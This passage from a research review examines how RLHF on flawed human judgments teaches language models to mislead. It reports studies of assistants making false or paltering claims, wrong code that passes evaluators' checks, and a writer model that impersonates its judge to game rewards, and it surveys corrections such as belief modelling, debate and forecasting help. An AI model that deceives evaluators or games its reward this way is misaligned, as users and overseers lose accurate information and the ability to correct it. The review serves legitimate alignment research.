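| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Present | 87.5% | 97.8% | 76.5% | 94.5% |
| Unknown to the assistant | 20.9% | 84.5% | 22.3% | 79.1% |
| Absent | 11.8% | 67.9% | 18.8% | 70.9% |

After training, when a product lacked a feature, both models claimed most of the time that it had the feature. For Llama-3-8B, these claims increased even more when the table left the feature blank. That case is closest to a forecast, because the assistant doesn't have the decisive fact either.

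Liang and colleagues tested whether the models had lost accurate information about the products or still had it but stopped reporting it. They gave the model multiple-choice questions about the products' features and treated the probability it assigned to an answer as its belief. They then calculated the correlation between these beliefs and the model's claims to users. Their "Bullshit Index" is 1 minus the absolute value of that correlation, so it is near 0 when claims depend closely on beliefs and near 1 when the two are unrelated.

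The index rose by 0.285 after RLHF (95% confidence interval 0.216 to 0.355). Liang and colleagues conclude that the model mostly stopped reporting what it believed, without becoming much more confused. A multiple-choice answer is an imperfect measure of belief, and a model that says yes to nearly everything will show a weak correlation between its statements and its beliefs, whatever it believes. But the conclusion fits how the model was rewarded, since users' ratings depended on what it told them.

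Some of the harm came from true statements. Liang and colleagues also studied paltering, which means misleading someone with selected facts, such as mentioning a fund's strong past returns and omitting its risks. Paltering was associated with a drop in the user's utility of 0.49 before RLHF and 0.89 after it, on a scale where buying an unsuitable product scores −1. The drop after RLHF was the largest for any of the four kinds of misleading language they studied. A check for false statements would miss paltering, because each sentence may be accurate on its own.

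The shop results probably overstate how much RLHF changes an assistant in ordinary use. The four kinds of misleading language became 27 to 58% more common in the shop, but only about 8 to 10% more common in 2,400 separate scenarios covering 100 other assistant roles. People agreed very little about which replies were misleading, although the judge model usually matched the majority view.

### Wrong answers that pass inspection

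In the shop, users could not check the assistant's claims. Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF also makes errors harder to catch when evaluators can check the model's answers. They used two models with about 7 billion parameters each, Llama-2-7B for reading comprehension questions and Deepseek-Coder-7B for programming.

In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes with the passage to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, they had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct and could run it on their own tests. The study involved 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew Python.

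The false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accept as correct. Wen and colleagues compared it on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and source of the reward | False positives before RLHF | After RLHF |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reading, human judgments of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
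| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The first and last rows show rises of 24.1 and 18.3 percentage points. Evaluators approved more outputs after RLHF in all three settings, but the models barely became more accurate. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they hadn't become careless.

For programming, Wen and colleagues used the two simplest tests as a stand-in for human judgment, because people in a pilot study wrote an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program. The trained model produced wrong programs that passed every test the evaluators wrote. Its programs were more tangled and had fewer helper functions, which made them harder to check by reading. When they trained models on actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate and their mistakes misled people far less often. This suggests that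 the flawed reward caused the problem.

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) reports serious problems in the code for the reading experiment. The code cut passages off so early that in 86 to 88% of cases the policy couldn't have worked out the right answer. The reward model wasn't given the passages, so it could only judge whether an argument sounded good.

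Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with general chatbot preferences as the reward. They gave both models the full passage, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and let the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original set-up it fell from about 52% to about 50%. When they kept the newer model but again withheld the text that the original set-up had left out, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose.

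This is strong evidence against one of the three results, but Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human evaluations or retrain the programming model. Missing text was less of a problem for programming, where it affected about a third of the prompts. They accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but doubt only that this experiment shows how strong the effect is in normal RLHF.

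Wen and colleagues defended their design in a reply published with *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a forum version of the critique. They argued that many developers cut long inputs, and that withholding the passage from the reward model was realistic because people rarely have time to check long documents. The original paper hadn't mentioned either choice, so readers couldn't have known that the model usually lacked the information it needed.

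With the full passage available in the repaired experiment, the policy could raise its score by being right, and training improved its answers. The flawed version may be a better guide to advice about the future, since neither the policy nor the reward model can look up what will happen. The comparison isn't exact, because a model can often make a reasonable forecast from general knowledge, whereas it could only guess from most of the shortened passages.

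### Messages that win over an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to compete for approval. The models wrote sales pitches, election messages and social media posts based on real product descriptions, candidate biographies and news stories. GPT-4o-mini played an audience of 20 people with different personalities, who chose between two messages without seeing the source material. The models then learned to imitate the messages that most of the audience preferred. In a second version, they also learned to predict the audience's comments.

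This method has no separate reward model, but like RLHF, it favours whatever looks good to the audience. GPT-4o checked the messages against the source material for misleading or harmful content. The results below are for the version with comments.

| Share of messages with | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misrepresentation in sales | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
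| Disinformation in elections | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Populist language in elections | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Encouragement of unsafe behaviour on social media | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |

Nine of the ten rates rose, although the models had instructions to be truthful. In one example, the trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material. El and Zou emphasise relative changes, such as a 188.6% increase in disinformation for Qwen's social media posts. In absolute terms, that is a rise from 1.7% to 4.8%, and most of the other changes are much smaller.

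Approval and dishonesty didn't always rise together. Qwen's sales pitches won only about 50.5% of contests against the untrained model's, so the extra misrepresentation brought almost no gain in approval. Llama's social media posts became more popular while containing less disinformation. Populist language also differs from the other categories, because voters may like it for its own sake without making any forecasting error.

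El and Zou tested whether the gains carried over to people by showing them pairs of product descriptions written by Llama. The participants preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%). This suggests that the simulated audience shared some of real people's tastes, but the test didn't measure whether the descriptions participants preferred were the misleading ones.

### Larger models

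The models trained in these three studies had 7 or 8 billion parameters and came out between 2023 and 2025, so they are much weaker than today's leading systems. A stronger model can more often earn a high score by answering correctly, but it may also be better at producing mistakes that evaluators miss. The experiments don't show which effect is larger.

Evidence from larger systems is limited and mixed. GPT-4o became more sycophantic after an update that rewarded user approval and made other changes. Selecting answers with Anthropic's reward model had little effect on how often the answers were disempowering. Neither case isolates the effect of training on user approval.

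## Correcting for what evaluators wrongly believe

An evaluator who picks a false assurance over an honest reply makes the wrong choice, but the choice still contains information about what the evaluator wants. A developer who knows what the evaluator expected to happen can recover some of that information by changing the formula that links rewards to choices. The evaluator's task and the labels stay the same.

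### From a mistaken choice back to a goal

In the television example, buying nothing is worth 0. Let g be the value of a set with 8K and b the value of a set without it. The developer knows neither number, but has found out how evaluators interpret the assistant's claims. If the assistant says a set has 8K, evaluators think there is a 90% chance that it does. If the assistant says it might have 8K, they put the chance at 50%. In fact, no set in the shop has 8K.

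Suppose evaluators compare each claim with the honest reply, after which the buyer buys nothing. They choose the firm claim 69% of the time and the hedged claim 50% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, these choices imply margins of 0.8 and 0, so

0.9g + 0.1b = 0.8

0.5g + 0.5b = 0

The only solution is g = 1 and b = −1. Since no set has 8K, either claim leads to a purchase worth −1, so the honest reply is better. Standard RLHF would have scored the firm claim 0.8 higher than the honest reply.

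If evaluators had seen only the firm claim, we would have one equation with two unknowns. The values g = 0 and b = 8 would fit it too, and an assistant trained on them would learn to sell sets without 8K.

The recovered values show how good each outcome would be. To judge a new reply, the developer also needs an accurate forecast of its outcome from another source. For a reply about a television, a specification sheet is enough. For advice about changing careers, the developer would need a model that forecasts better than the evaluators, or records of what happened to people who took similar advice.

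Known errors can even help us infer what people prefer. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person avoids a hole whatever the nearby rewards are worth, so their behaviour doesn't show which reward they prefer. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, which reveals their preference.

Marklund and Van Roy's bootstrapped return can't separate evaluators' goals from their beliefs when the evaluators compare single answers, so the developer has to learn the beliefs another way.

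### What feedback determines when beliefs are known

Lang and colleagues work out how far this correction can go. They write the evaluator's beliefs as a matrix B, with a row for each observation and a column for each sequence of events that might lie behind it. For the television, the matrix is:

| What the evaluator reads | Set has 8K | Set lacks 8K |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Firm claim | 0.9 | 0.1 |
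| Hedged claim | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Multiplying B by the true return G gives the returns the evaluator expects, and unlimited comparisons determine these up to a constant. If a different return function G + G′ also fits the choices, then, apart from a constant, B·G′ = 0, so G′ averages to zero under every belief the evaluator holds. For example, with only the firm claim, lowering g by 1 and raising b by 9 leaves the evaluator's expected return unchanged.

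The return must also be a sum of rewards for individual states, which rules out some of these changes. Lang and colleagues call what remains the ambiguity:

ker B ∩ im Γ

Here ker B contains the changes to the return function that never affect a choice, and im Γ contains the return functions that some set of state rewards can produce. If zero is the only function in both, the choices determine the true return function up to a constant, however wrong the evaluator's beliefs are.

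The ambiguity remains in the CUDA example. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, so the developer can infer only an average value for the two cases from the evaluator's choices. A return function that gives a huge reward to success with suppressed errors can fit those choices perfectly. An agent trained on it would hide errors even though the developer modeled the evaluator's beliefs exactly.

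In another example, an agent installs Python and can then install NumPy, a library for numerical work. A successful NumPy installation normally adds nothing to the log, so the log looks the same as if NumPy had not been installed. The agent can turn on verbose logging to show that the installation worked, but the evaluator dislikes the long output. The evaluator's choices leave only one change open, and no set of state rewards could produce it, so the ambiguity does vanish here.

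Lang and colleagues tested the correction on a synthetic evaluator, using its exact choice probabilities instead of sampled labels.

| Task | Evaluator's belief about a short log | Standard RLHF | RLHF with known beliefs | Best policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CUDA | 50% chance of a hidden failure | Hides errors | Hides errors | Shows errors |
| CUDA | 90% chance of a hidden failure | Tries CUDA and shows errors | Stops | Stops |
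| NumPy | 90% chance of a successful installation | Skips NumPy | Installs it with normal logging | Installs it with normal logging |
| NumPy | 10% chance of a successful installation | Installs it with verbose logging | Installs it with normal logging | Installs it with normal logging |

The correction found the best policy in three of the four cases, but Lang and colleagues attribute the success with CUDA to luck, because the ambiguity remained. They also describe a case in which some return functions that fit the evaluator's choices lead to worse behaviour than standard RLHF. So even a developer who knows the evaluator's beliefs needs a cautious way to choose among the rewards that fit.

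In practice, developers will know B only approximately. Lang and colleagues prove that if there is no ambiguity and the error in B has a small enough size ρ, the error in the inferred return is at most

ρ · ‖G‖ · Q

where Q depends on B and becomes large when B is close to leaving an ambiguity. The television example shows why this matters. Suppose the developer thinks that evaluators give the firm claim a 95% chance of being true, when they really give it 90%. The equations then yield g = 0.89 instead of 1. Now suppose evaluators give the firm claim only a 55% chance, and the developer assumes 60%. The error is still five percentage points, but g comes out as 0.5. The correction is more reliable when evaluators expect clearly different things from different outputs.

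### Beliefs about features

People don't assign probabilities to every possible sequence of events, and nobody could write down a matrix of them for real advice. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, instead assume that a person thinks in terms of features, such as whether a program is valid or has a security hole. Let R list how much the person likes each feature. The true return of a sequence of events ξ and the evaluator's rating of an observation o are then

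G(ξ) = ⟨λ(ξ), R⟩ and G_O(o) = ⟨ε(o), R⟩

where λ(ξ) lists how strongly each feature is really present, ε(o) lists how strongly the evaluator believes it is, and the angle brackets mean multiplying matching entries and adding up the results.

One example is a child called Alice, who rates four stories:

| Story | Rule-breaking | Non-linear storytelling | Scariness | Moral lessons | Alice's rating |
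| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

The only weights that produce these ratings are −2 for rule-breaking, 2 for non-linear storytelling, 1 for scariness and −1 for moral lessons. Four ratings are therefore enough to predict how much Alice will like any other story. Three would be enough if the developer already knew, for instance, that children who like scary stories dislike moral lessons to the same degree.

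Alice perceives the stories correctly. In another example, an evaluator rates four programs and overlooks a security hole in one of them. The evaluator believes that none of the four has a hole, so the weight on security holes doesn't affect the ratings. A reward function that favours holes therefore fits the ratings as well as one that penalises them.

Adding one program in which the evaluator notices a hole solves the problem. Suppose validity adds 2 points to a program's score and a hole subtracts 5. Two valid programs each have a hole, but the evaluator notices only one of the holes and rates the programs 2 and −3. A standard reward model that can't distinguish the programs will learn a score of about −0.5 for both. A developer who knows what the evaluator noticed can infer the value of validity from the 2 and the penalty for a hole from the difference between the ratings, and so give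 both programs −3.

Lang and Forré call a belief model complete if it leaves no ambiguity. This requires evaluators to notice each kind of problem some of the time, but not every instance of it. The same applies to forecasts. If evaluators don't foresee that a certain drug causes nausea, their judgments of other drugs can still show how much they mind nausea. But if they never foresee a kind of harm in any answer, their labels contain no information about how bad it is.

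### A language model as a stand-in

Nobody has a full list of the features a person cares about. Lang and Forré prove that a substitute list works if it can reproduce every combination of true returns and ratings that the person's own features allow, and leaves no ambiguity. It is enough that some linear formula, which the developer doesn't need to know, translates the substitute features into the person's features, for both the facts and the person's beliefs.

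They propose using a language model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while reading, as the substitute features. Earlier research suggests that many human concepts correspond to linear patterns in these activations. The procedure has four steps:

1. Give the evaluator's observations to a version of the model that understands them as the evaluator does, and record its activations.
2. Fit a linear function that predicts the evaluator's ratings from these activations.
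3. Apply the same function to the activations of a highly capable model that reads everything that happened.
4. Train the policy on the resulting scores.

The first step is the most speculative, and Lang and Forré suggest three ways to do it.

- **Show the capable model only what the evaluator saw.** This is reasonable if both lack the same information. It won't correct an evaluator who makes worse forecasts than the model from the same text.
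- **Prompt or fine-tune the model to think like a typical evaluator.** This may change what the model writes without changing its activations. Other researchers have sometimes been able to tell from a model's activations that a statement was false even when the model asserted it.
- **Use an earlier training checkpoint.** A less capable version might have the same blind spots as a person, but it might also make quite different mistakes.

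Lang and Forré present no experiments. They recommend starting with synthetic evaluators whose beliefs are known, and testing separately whether a model's activations can represent a person's mistakes. They also assume numerical ratings. Pairwise comparisons determine the ratings only up to a constant, which can distort the inferred return when the total strength of the features varies.

When the output is advice, "everything that happened" in the third step includes what the user did afterwards. The capable model would have to predict this, or the developer would have to wait to find out.

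### Earlier work on inferring beliefs from behaviour

Researchers first studied false beliefs in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from what people do rather than from their comparisons. Researchers who use this method usually assume that people act almost optimally apart from random mistakes. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) show how this assumption can fail, using the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. The student misjudged the time and didn't want to miss the deadline or lose sleep over it, but an algorithm that allows only random mistakes can't distinguish that misjudgment from a preference for the outcome.

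Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, inferred preferences, beliefs and susceptibility to temptation together. Their program calculates how likely a person with each possible combination of the three would be to act as observed, then uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each combination. In one example, a person takes a long route to a vegetarian cafe, past a noodle shop that is closed. The person may have wanted noodles and not known that the shop was closed, or may have been avoiding a tempting doughnut shop on the shorter route.

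Human judges who saw the route gave similar explanations. In another test, the person chose the doughnut shop in two out of three episodes. The program gave a 59% probability that the person still preferred the cafe, and 54% of 50 human judges thought so too. The margin of error for the judges was seven points, so they may have been evenly split. Because the person was fictional, the test could show only whether the program reasons as people do.

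Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, studied people's false beliefs about how actions affect the world. Their algorithm first takes people's actions in tasks with known goals and finds the beliefs under which those actions would make the most sense. It then uses these beliefs to infer people's goals in new tasks.

The researchers tested the algorithm with 12 people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft between two flags. The players often crashed, apparently because they underestimated gravity, and the algorithm inferred that they were playing as if the game ran more slowly than it did. The researchers then had a program replace each command with the action that would have the effect the player seemed to expect. Players landed successfully more often and crashed less. Their agreement that the game had carried out their intended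 actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a 7-point scale.

This is good evidence that researchers can learn people's false beliefs well enough to help them, although the learned rules had at most seven adjustable numbers. Reddy and colleagues used only simulated people to test whether the algorithm could recover unknown rewards. It succeeded when it first learned the beliefs from tasks with known rewards. A method that learned beliefs and rewards at the same time did much worse, though still better than chance.

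Shah and colleagues tried to learn people's biases without specifying their type in advance. They trained a neural network to imitate how simulated people turn rewards into plans, then searched for the rewards that best explained the people's behaviour. This sometimes worked better than assuming the wrong bias, but the loss from the network's own planning errors was far larger than the gain. A better network might change that. Shah and colleagues concluded that, for the foreseeable future, developers would need to combine data with what psychologists already know about human biases.

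### Why behaviour alone is not enough

There is also a more basic obstacle. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide a person into a reward function and a "planner" that turns rewards into behaviour. The planner includes all of the person's biases and false beliefs. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose an observer already knows what the person would do in every situation. Watching for longer can't add anything.
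2. Any reward function is compatible with this behaviour, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and simply does what the person does.
3. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help, because some absurd explanations are among the simplest. One is that the person wants nothing and acts by rote. Another is that the person is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what they do at every moment.
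4. Reversing both the reward and the planner leaves the behaviour unchanged. A person who pursues a goal competently acts just like one who wants the opposite and always fails, and the two explanations are about equally simple.
5. A sensible explanation is probably more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to specify how strongly each bias affects each decision.

Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture the last step, but the reversal in step 4 is a serious problem even without it. In the television shop, evaluators valued a set with 8K at 1 and a set without it at −1, and they gave the firm claim a 90% chance of being true. Evaluators with the opposite values, who think a firm claim means only a 10% chance of 8K, would expect 0.1 × (−1) + 0.9 × 1 = 0.8 from the firm claim and 0 from the hedged one, so they would make the same choices. No number of further comparisons between these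 replies would distinguish the two groups.

Armstrong and Mindermann see "no reason for despair", because people constantly judge what others want and where they are being irrational, and often agree. To do this, people must share assumptions beyond observed behaviour and a preference for simple explanations. An algorithm that infers preferences needs some of these assumptions too. Shah and colleagues consider two. One is that people are reasonably good at getting what they want, which rules out the explanation that they want the opposite of what they pursue. The other is that the researcher knows what people want in some tasks.

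In RLHF, developers could give evaluators a known goal, for example by paying them to find an 8K TV, and measure how much they trust the assistant's claims. Developers could then use that measurement to interpret evaluators' choices when their goals are unknown. This works only if people form beliefs in the same way in both settings, but Shah and colleagues warn that people probably have different biases in different tasks.

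A simpler option is to ask evaluators what they expect. An evaluator who reports a 90% chance of 8K is very unlikely to belong to the group with reversed values. The developers in METR's first trial gave numerical forecasts before each task, so collecting such answers is practical. This approach assumes that people roughly mean what they say, which is much safer than assuming that they forecast well, though a strict sceptic could object that a stated belief is just more behaviour. Deciding what to ask about is a greater difficulty. A developer can ask about a television's resolution because it is an obvious concern, but may not think to ask about a side effect that nobody has foreseen.

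## Helping evaluators foresee consequences before they judge

Developers can try to help evaluators make better forecasts before they choose, instead of correcting for mistaken forecasts afterwards. Developers can then train on the resulting labels as usual.

Most experiments on this kind of assistance test whether people can recognise a correct answer that the researchers already know. Assistance that works in these experiments may not help people predict consequences, because the helper may not know what will happen either.

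### Critiques

A critique is text, usually written by a model, that describes possible flaws in an output. A critique of medical advice might include a warning that the recommended drug interacts with one the patient already takes. An evaluator who had overlooked the interaction would then have a reason to expect a worse result.

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested how much of an AI's analysis people should see. The task was to check 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini. An AI fact-checker split each sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, and gave its reasoning and a verdict. Alone, it was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 80.6% for a majority vote of unassisted people. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%.

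The researchers therefore let the AI decide the other sentences and tested ten ways of helping people judge these 280. Search results and quotations helped people when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. When people also saw the AI's explanation, verdict and confidence, they relied too much on the AI. Accuracy across all the sentences was 89.3% when people checked the 280 unaided and 91.3% when they saw only the evidence. The whole gain came from the 280, which implies that people's accuracy on them rose from 71% to about 85%.

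As people got better at the task with practice, the evidence stopped helping, and the forms of help that pushed them towards a verdict made them less accurate.

Other results are less encouraging. Jain and colleagues note that CriticGPT, OpenAI's model for critiquing answers, outperformed individual people, but people working with it did no better than the model alone. In the two human studies in *Confirmation bias* (2025), more structured forms of help had no overall advantage over letting people consult a model.

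Evaluators can check a factual claim on a web page, but no page records how a particular patient will respond to a treatment next year, so the closest equivalent is a record of how similar patients fared. Judging from the fact-checking study, it seems sensible to show evaluators that record without a recommendation, though nobody appears to have tested this on forecasts.

### Debate

In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers and the evaluator decides which is right. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems that know more than their evaluators. They hoped lying would be a losing strategy, because the opponent gains by exposing the lie. When the evaluator is comparing two pieces of advice, each debater has a reason to point out the bad consequences of the advice its opponent defends.

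Two studies compared debate with a single adviser who argued for an answer that was wrong about half the time. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, 2025) asked 68 people with firm views on COVID-19 to judge whether claims about the disease were true. Two copies of GPT-4o argued for three rounds, and the participants could question them. Carro, Mester and colleagues (*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, 2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known scientific and technological developments. Their participants chose between two statements, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

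| Claims | Help | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| COVID-19 | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| COVID-19 | Single adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Science and technology | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Science and technology | Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Debate helped in both studies, but the single adviser didn't. The single-adviser setup is closer to ordinary RLHF, in which evaluators read an answer that nobody challenges.

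The larger gain is less impressive given its low starting point. Carro and colleagues made sure about half their participants began with a false belief about the general topic, which helps explain why accuracy started below 50%. After the debate, people were still wrong 42% of the time. Combining several people's answers, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate with one another produced no additional gain.

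Debate is less reliable when a model is the evaluator. In the same study, it raised accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% for GPT-5.2 but lowered it from 72.3% to 47.5% for Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model.

All these claims had settled answers, and the debaters on COVID-19 could cite published sources. Two models debating whether someone should change careers have no source for how the change will turn out. They might still help by mentioning a consequence the evaluator would have missed. But giving each side equal space doesn't show how likely the consequences are. An evaluator who hears one vivid argument about a risk with a 2% chance and another about a benefit with a 60% chance may treat them as equally likely.

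### Splitting a judgment into smaller ones

In a 2018 paper, Leike and colleagues proposed a more ambitious form of help called recursive reward modelling. Developers first train helper models on narrow tasks that people can evaluate. People then use these helpers to evaluate a harder task, and developers use those judgments to train a model for it. That model can help people evaluate still harder tasks. To judge a computer chip design, for example, an evaluator might use one helper that calculates how hot the chip will get and another that estimates how long it will last.

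Splitting the judgment suits consequences that depend on a chain of events. The doctor in the earlier example knows what a drug does but misjudges whether the patient will finish the course. Suppose the drug works 80% of the time if the patient finishes it and never works otherwise. A doctor who thinks the patient is 95% likely to finish expects success 76% of the time. If a helper has good evidence that only half of such patients finish, the figure drops to 40%. Splitting the judgment lets the helper correct the doctor's estimate of whether the patient will finish while keeping the doctor's sound knowledge of the drug.

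Splitting can also go wrong. A consequence that falls outside the chosen parts gets no attention. The parts may also interact, as when the patients who stop taking a drug are the ones it makes ill. If evaluators misjudge the helpers' work at the first stage, the helpers learn the mistake and repeat it at every later stage.

There is little direct evidence about the full procedure. The closest test is in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025), where people judged answers, then critiques of answers, then critiques of critiques. On mathematics problems from China's university entrance exam, a small Qwen model was right 46.1% of the time, and people solving the problems themselves did worse. People who critiqued the model's answers reached the right answer 53.1% of the time, and those who critiqued its critiques did so 56.3% of the time.

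So people could improve on the work of a model that was better than they were at the original task. But a careful reader can find a mathematical error in the text itself, while a forecast can contain no such error and still turn out wrong. A critique of the critique contains no more information about the future than the original answer did.

### Forecasts from a model

A helper can also give evaluators a probability for each important consequence. Suppose an evaluator compares advice to change careers with advice to stay. A successful change is worth 1, a failed one −1, and staying 0. The evaluator thinks the change has a 90% chance of success, but a good forecaster estimates 30%.

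| How the evaluator uses the forecast | Believed chance of success | Expected value of changing | Chance of preferring that advice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ignores it | 90% | 0.8 | 69% |
| Averages it with their own estimate | 60% | 0.2 | 55% |
| Accepts it | 30% | −0.4 | 40% |

An evaluator who gives the forecast half the weight still prefers the worse advice most of the time. Evaluators therefore need both an accurate forecaster and the ability to tell when to trust it. Nobody seems to have measured how much forecasts improve preference labels, but there is good evidence on the forecasters themselves.

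Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs tournaments that compare AI systems with professional forecasters who have excellent records on the site. In the summer 2026 tournament, ten professionals beat a team of the ten best AI systems by an average of 0.26 points per question, as Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. For a yes-or-no question, the score is

100 · ln(p_AI / p_human)

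where each p is the probability that a team gave to what actually happened. If the professionals gave the true outcome 60%, a score of −0.26 corresponds to an AI forecast of 59.8%. The difference is far too small to be statistically significant. In the second quarter of 2025, the AI team scored −20, which corresponds to a forecast of only 49% in the same case.

The professionals are still slightly better as individuals, since four of the ten beat every AI system. Choosing the right systems also matters. A team of all 274 scored −12.08, much worse than the team of the best ten.

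ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, has produced similar results. It compares AI systems with superforecasters, people who have done exceptionally well in forecasting tournaments. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) reports that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. Good Judgment, a company whose business is human forecasting, objects in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts all date from 2024. The institute acknowledges that its statistical adjustment for this becomes less reliable over time. The Metaculus result doesn't have this weakness, because its professionals answered the same questions as the AI systems in the same season.

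### Which consequences the forecasts cover

The questions in Metaculus's spring 2026 tournament included how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter and what petrol would cost in the United States in April. All the questions concerned events that would happen within a few months and that somebody would record. Good Judgment points out in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* that the questions resolved so far on ForecastBench also lean towards the shortest horizons.

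AI forecasts should therefore help most when the value of an output depends on events that happen soon, happen often and are recorded. Good candidates include advice about when to fix a mortgage rate and business plans that depend on next quarter's fuel prices. The tournaments give much less reason to trust a forecast of whether a particular person will regret leaving a partner, or of how well a program will meet requirements that change over five years.

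Evaluators also need conditional forecasts, which predict what will happen if the user follows the advice. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year earlier, and they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Experts Alexander consulted in November 2026 thought AI was still worse at conditional questions than top superforecasters, and wouldn't guess whether it was better or worse than an average smart person.

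Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead an evaluator. People who follow advice to see a specialist may have worse health a year later than people who don't, because they were sicker to begin with. An evaluator who marks the advice down for this mistakes a sign of illness for an effect of the advice. The evaluator needs a causal forecast, which compares what would happen to the same person if they saw the specialist and if they didn't.

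Alexander suggests that AI systems could approximate this by comparing forecasts that differ only in the action, and doing so for many combinations of circumstances, such as how ill the person already is. At least one company does something similar, but no study shows how well it works. The Forecasting Research Institute is testing causal forecasts in Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one decision and see what difference it makes.

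### Explanations that direct attention

Sometimes the evaluator has the necessary knowledge but is thinking about something else, and a hint can be enough. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) studied such hints in *Asking Smarter Questions*, using a robot arm that carries a mug of coffee. The arm should keep the mug upright and close to the table, and stay away from a laptop and a person. Someone demonstrating the task may focus on the laptop and forget about the person, so the robot learns little about how important it is to keep its distance from the person.

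The robot uses its record of what the demonstrations covered in two ways. It first discards what it has inferred about the neglected feature, while keeping what it learned about the others. This makes it ask about pairs of movements that differ mainly in that feature. It then tells the evaluator which feature it is unsure about and asks them to focus on it. The assumed chance of choosing movement A over B is

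σ(Σ β_i · w_i · [φ_i(A) − φ_i(B)])

where φ_i measures feature i, w_i is how much the person cares about it and β_i is how much attention they pay to it. With β_i = 0, a feature has no influence on the choice, even if the person cares about it a great deal. After a hint, the robot sets β to zero for every feature it didn't name.

In a user study, 12 people tried all four combinations of the robot's ordinary or revised starting beliefs, with or without a hint. In each combination, they answered ten comparisons for each of two tasks. Revising the beliefs and giving a hint each significantly improved the learned reward, and the hint helped more when the beliefs were revised. Participants found the comparisons easier with a hint and understood their purpose better. They didn't feel significantly better able to express what the robot needed to learn, and showed no clear preference for hints.

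One participant was unsure how much priority to give the named feature over the others. The simulations suggest that this is a real weakness. When the demonstrations had neglected only one feature, hints quickly improved the learned reward at first, but then it got worse. The answers showed how people felt about the neglected feature but not how to weigh it against the others.

The study tests attention more than foresight. Participants saw each movement in full, knew all four goals and always got a hint that named the right feature. A comparable hint for someone evaluating a program would be to consider what happens when traffic doubles. That might help an experienced engineer notice a problem, but it wouldn't help someone who knows nothing about scaling.

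Hints could still help with the belief correction that Lang and Forré propose, because naming a harm that evaluators overlook in a few comparisons would show how much they mind it.

### When the helper misleads

A helper can mislead an evaluator just as the output can. In the COVID-19 study by Rahman and colleagues, only 49.3% of people who began with the right answer still had it after a single adviser argued for the wrong one. If developers reward a helper for being persuasive or well liked, they recreate the problem the helper was meant to solve.

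One response is to give the helper an opponent. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested this in training. One model wrote solutions to mathematics problems, and a weaker model judged whether the final answers were right. The writer's reward, r, was the share of the judge's eight votes that accepted the answer. In some runs, a critic argued that the solution was wrong and received a reward of 1 − r.

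Without a critic, the writer learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or the critic. About 30% of the way through training, roughly 90% of its solutions contained such comments. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell from a peak of 72.6%. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level for much longer. Training on the correct answers instead of the judge's votes gave 77.3% accuracy.

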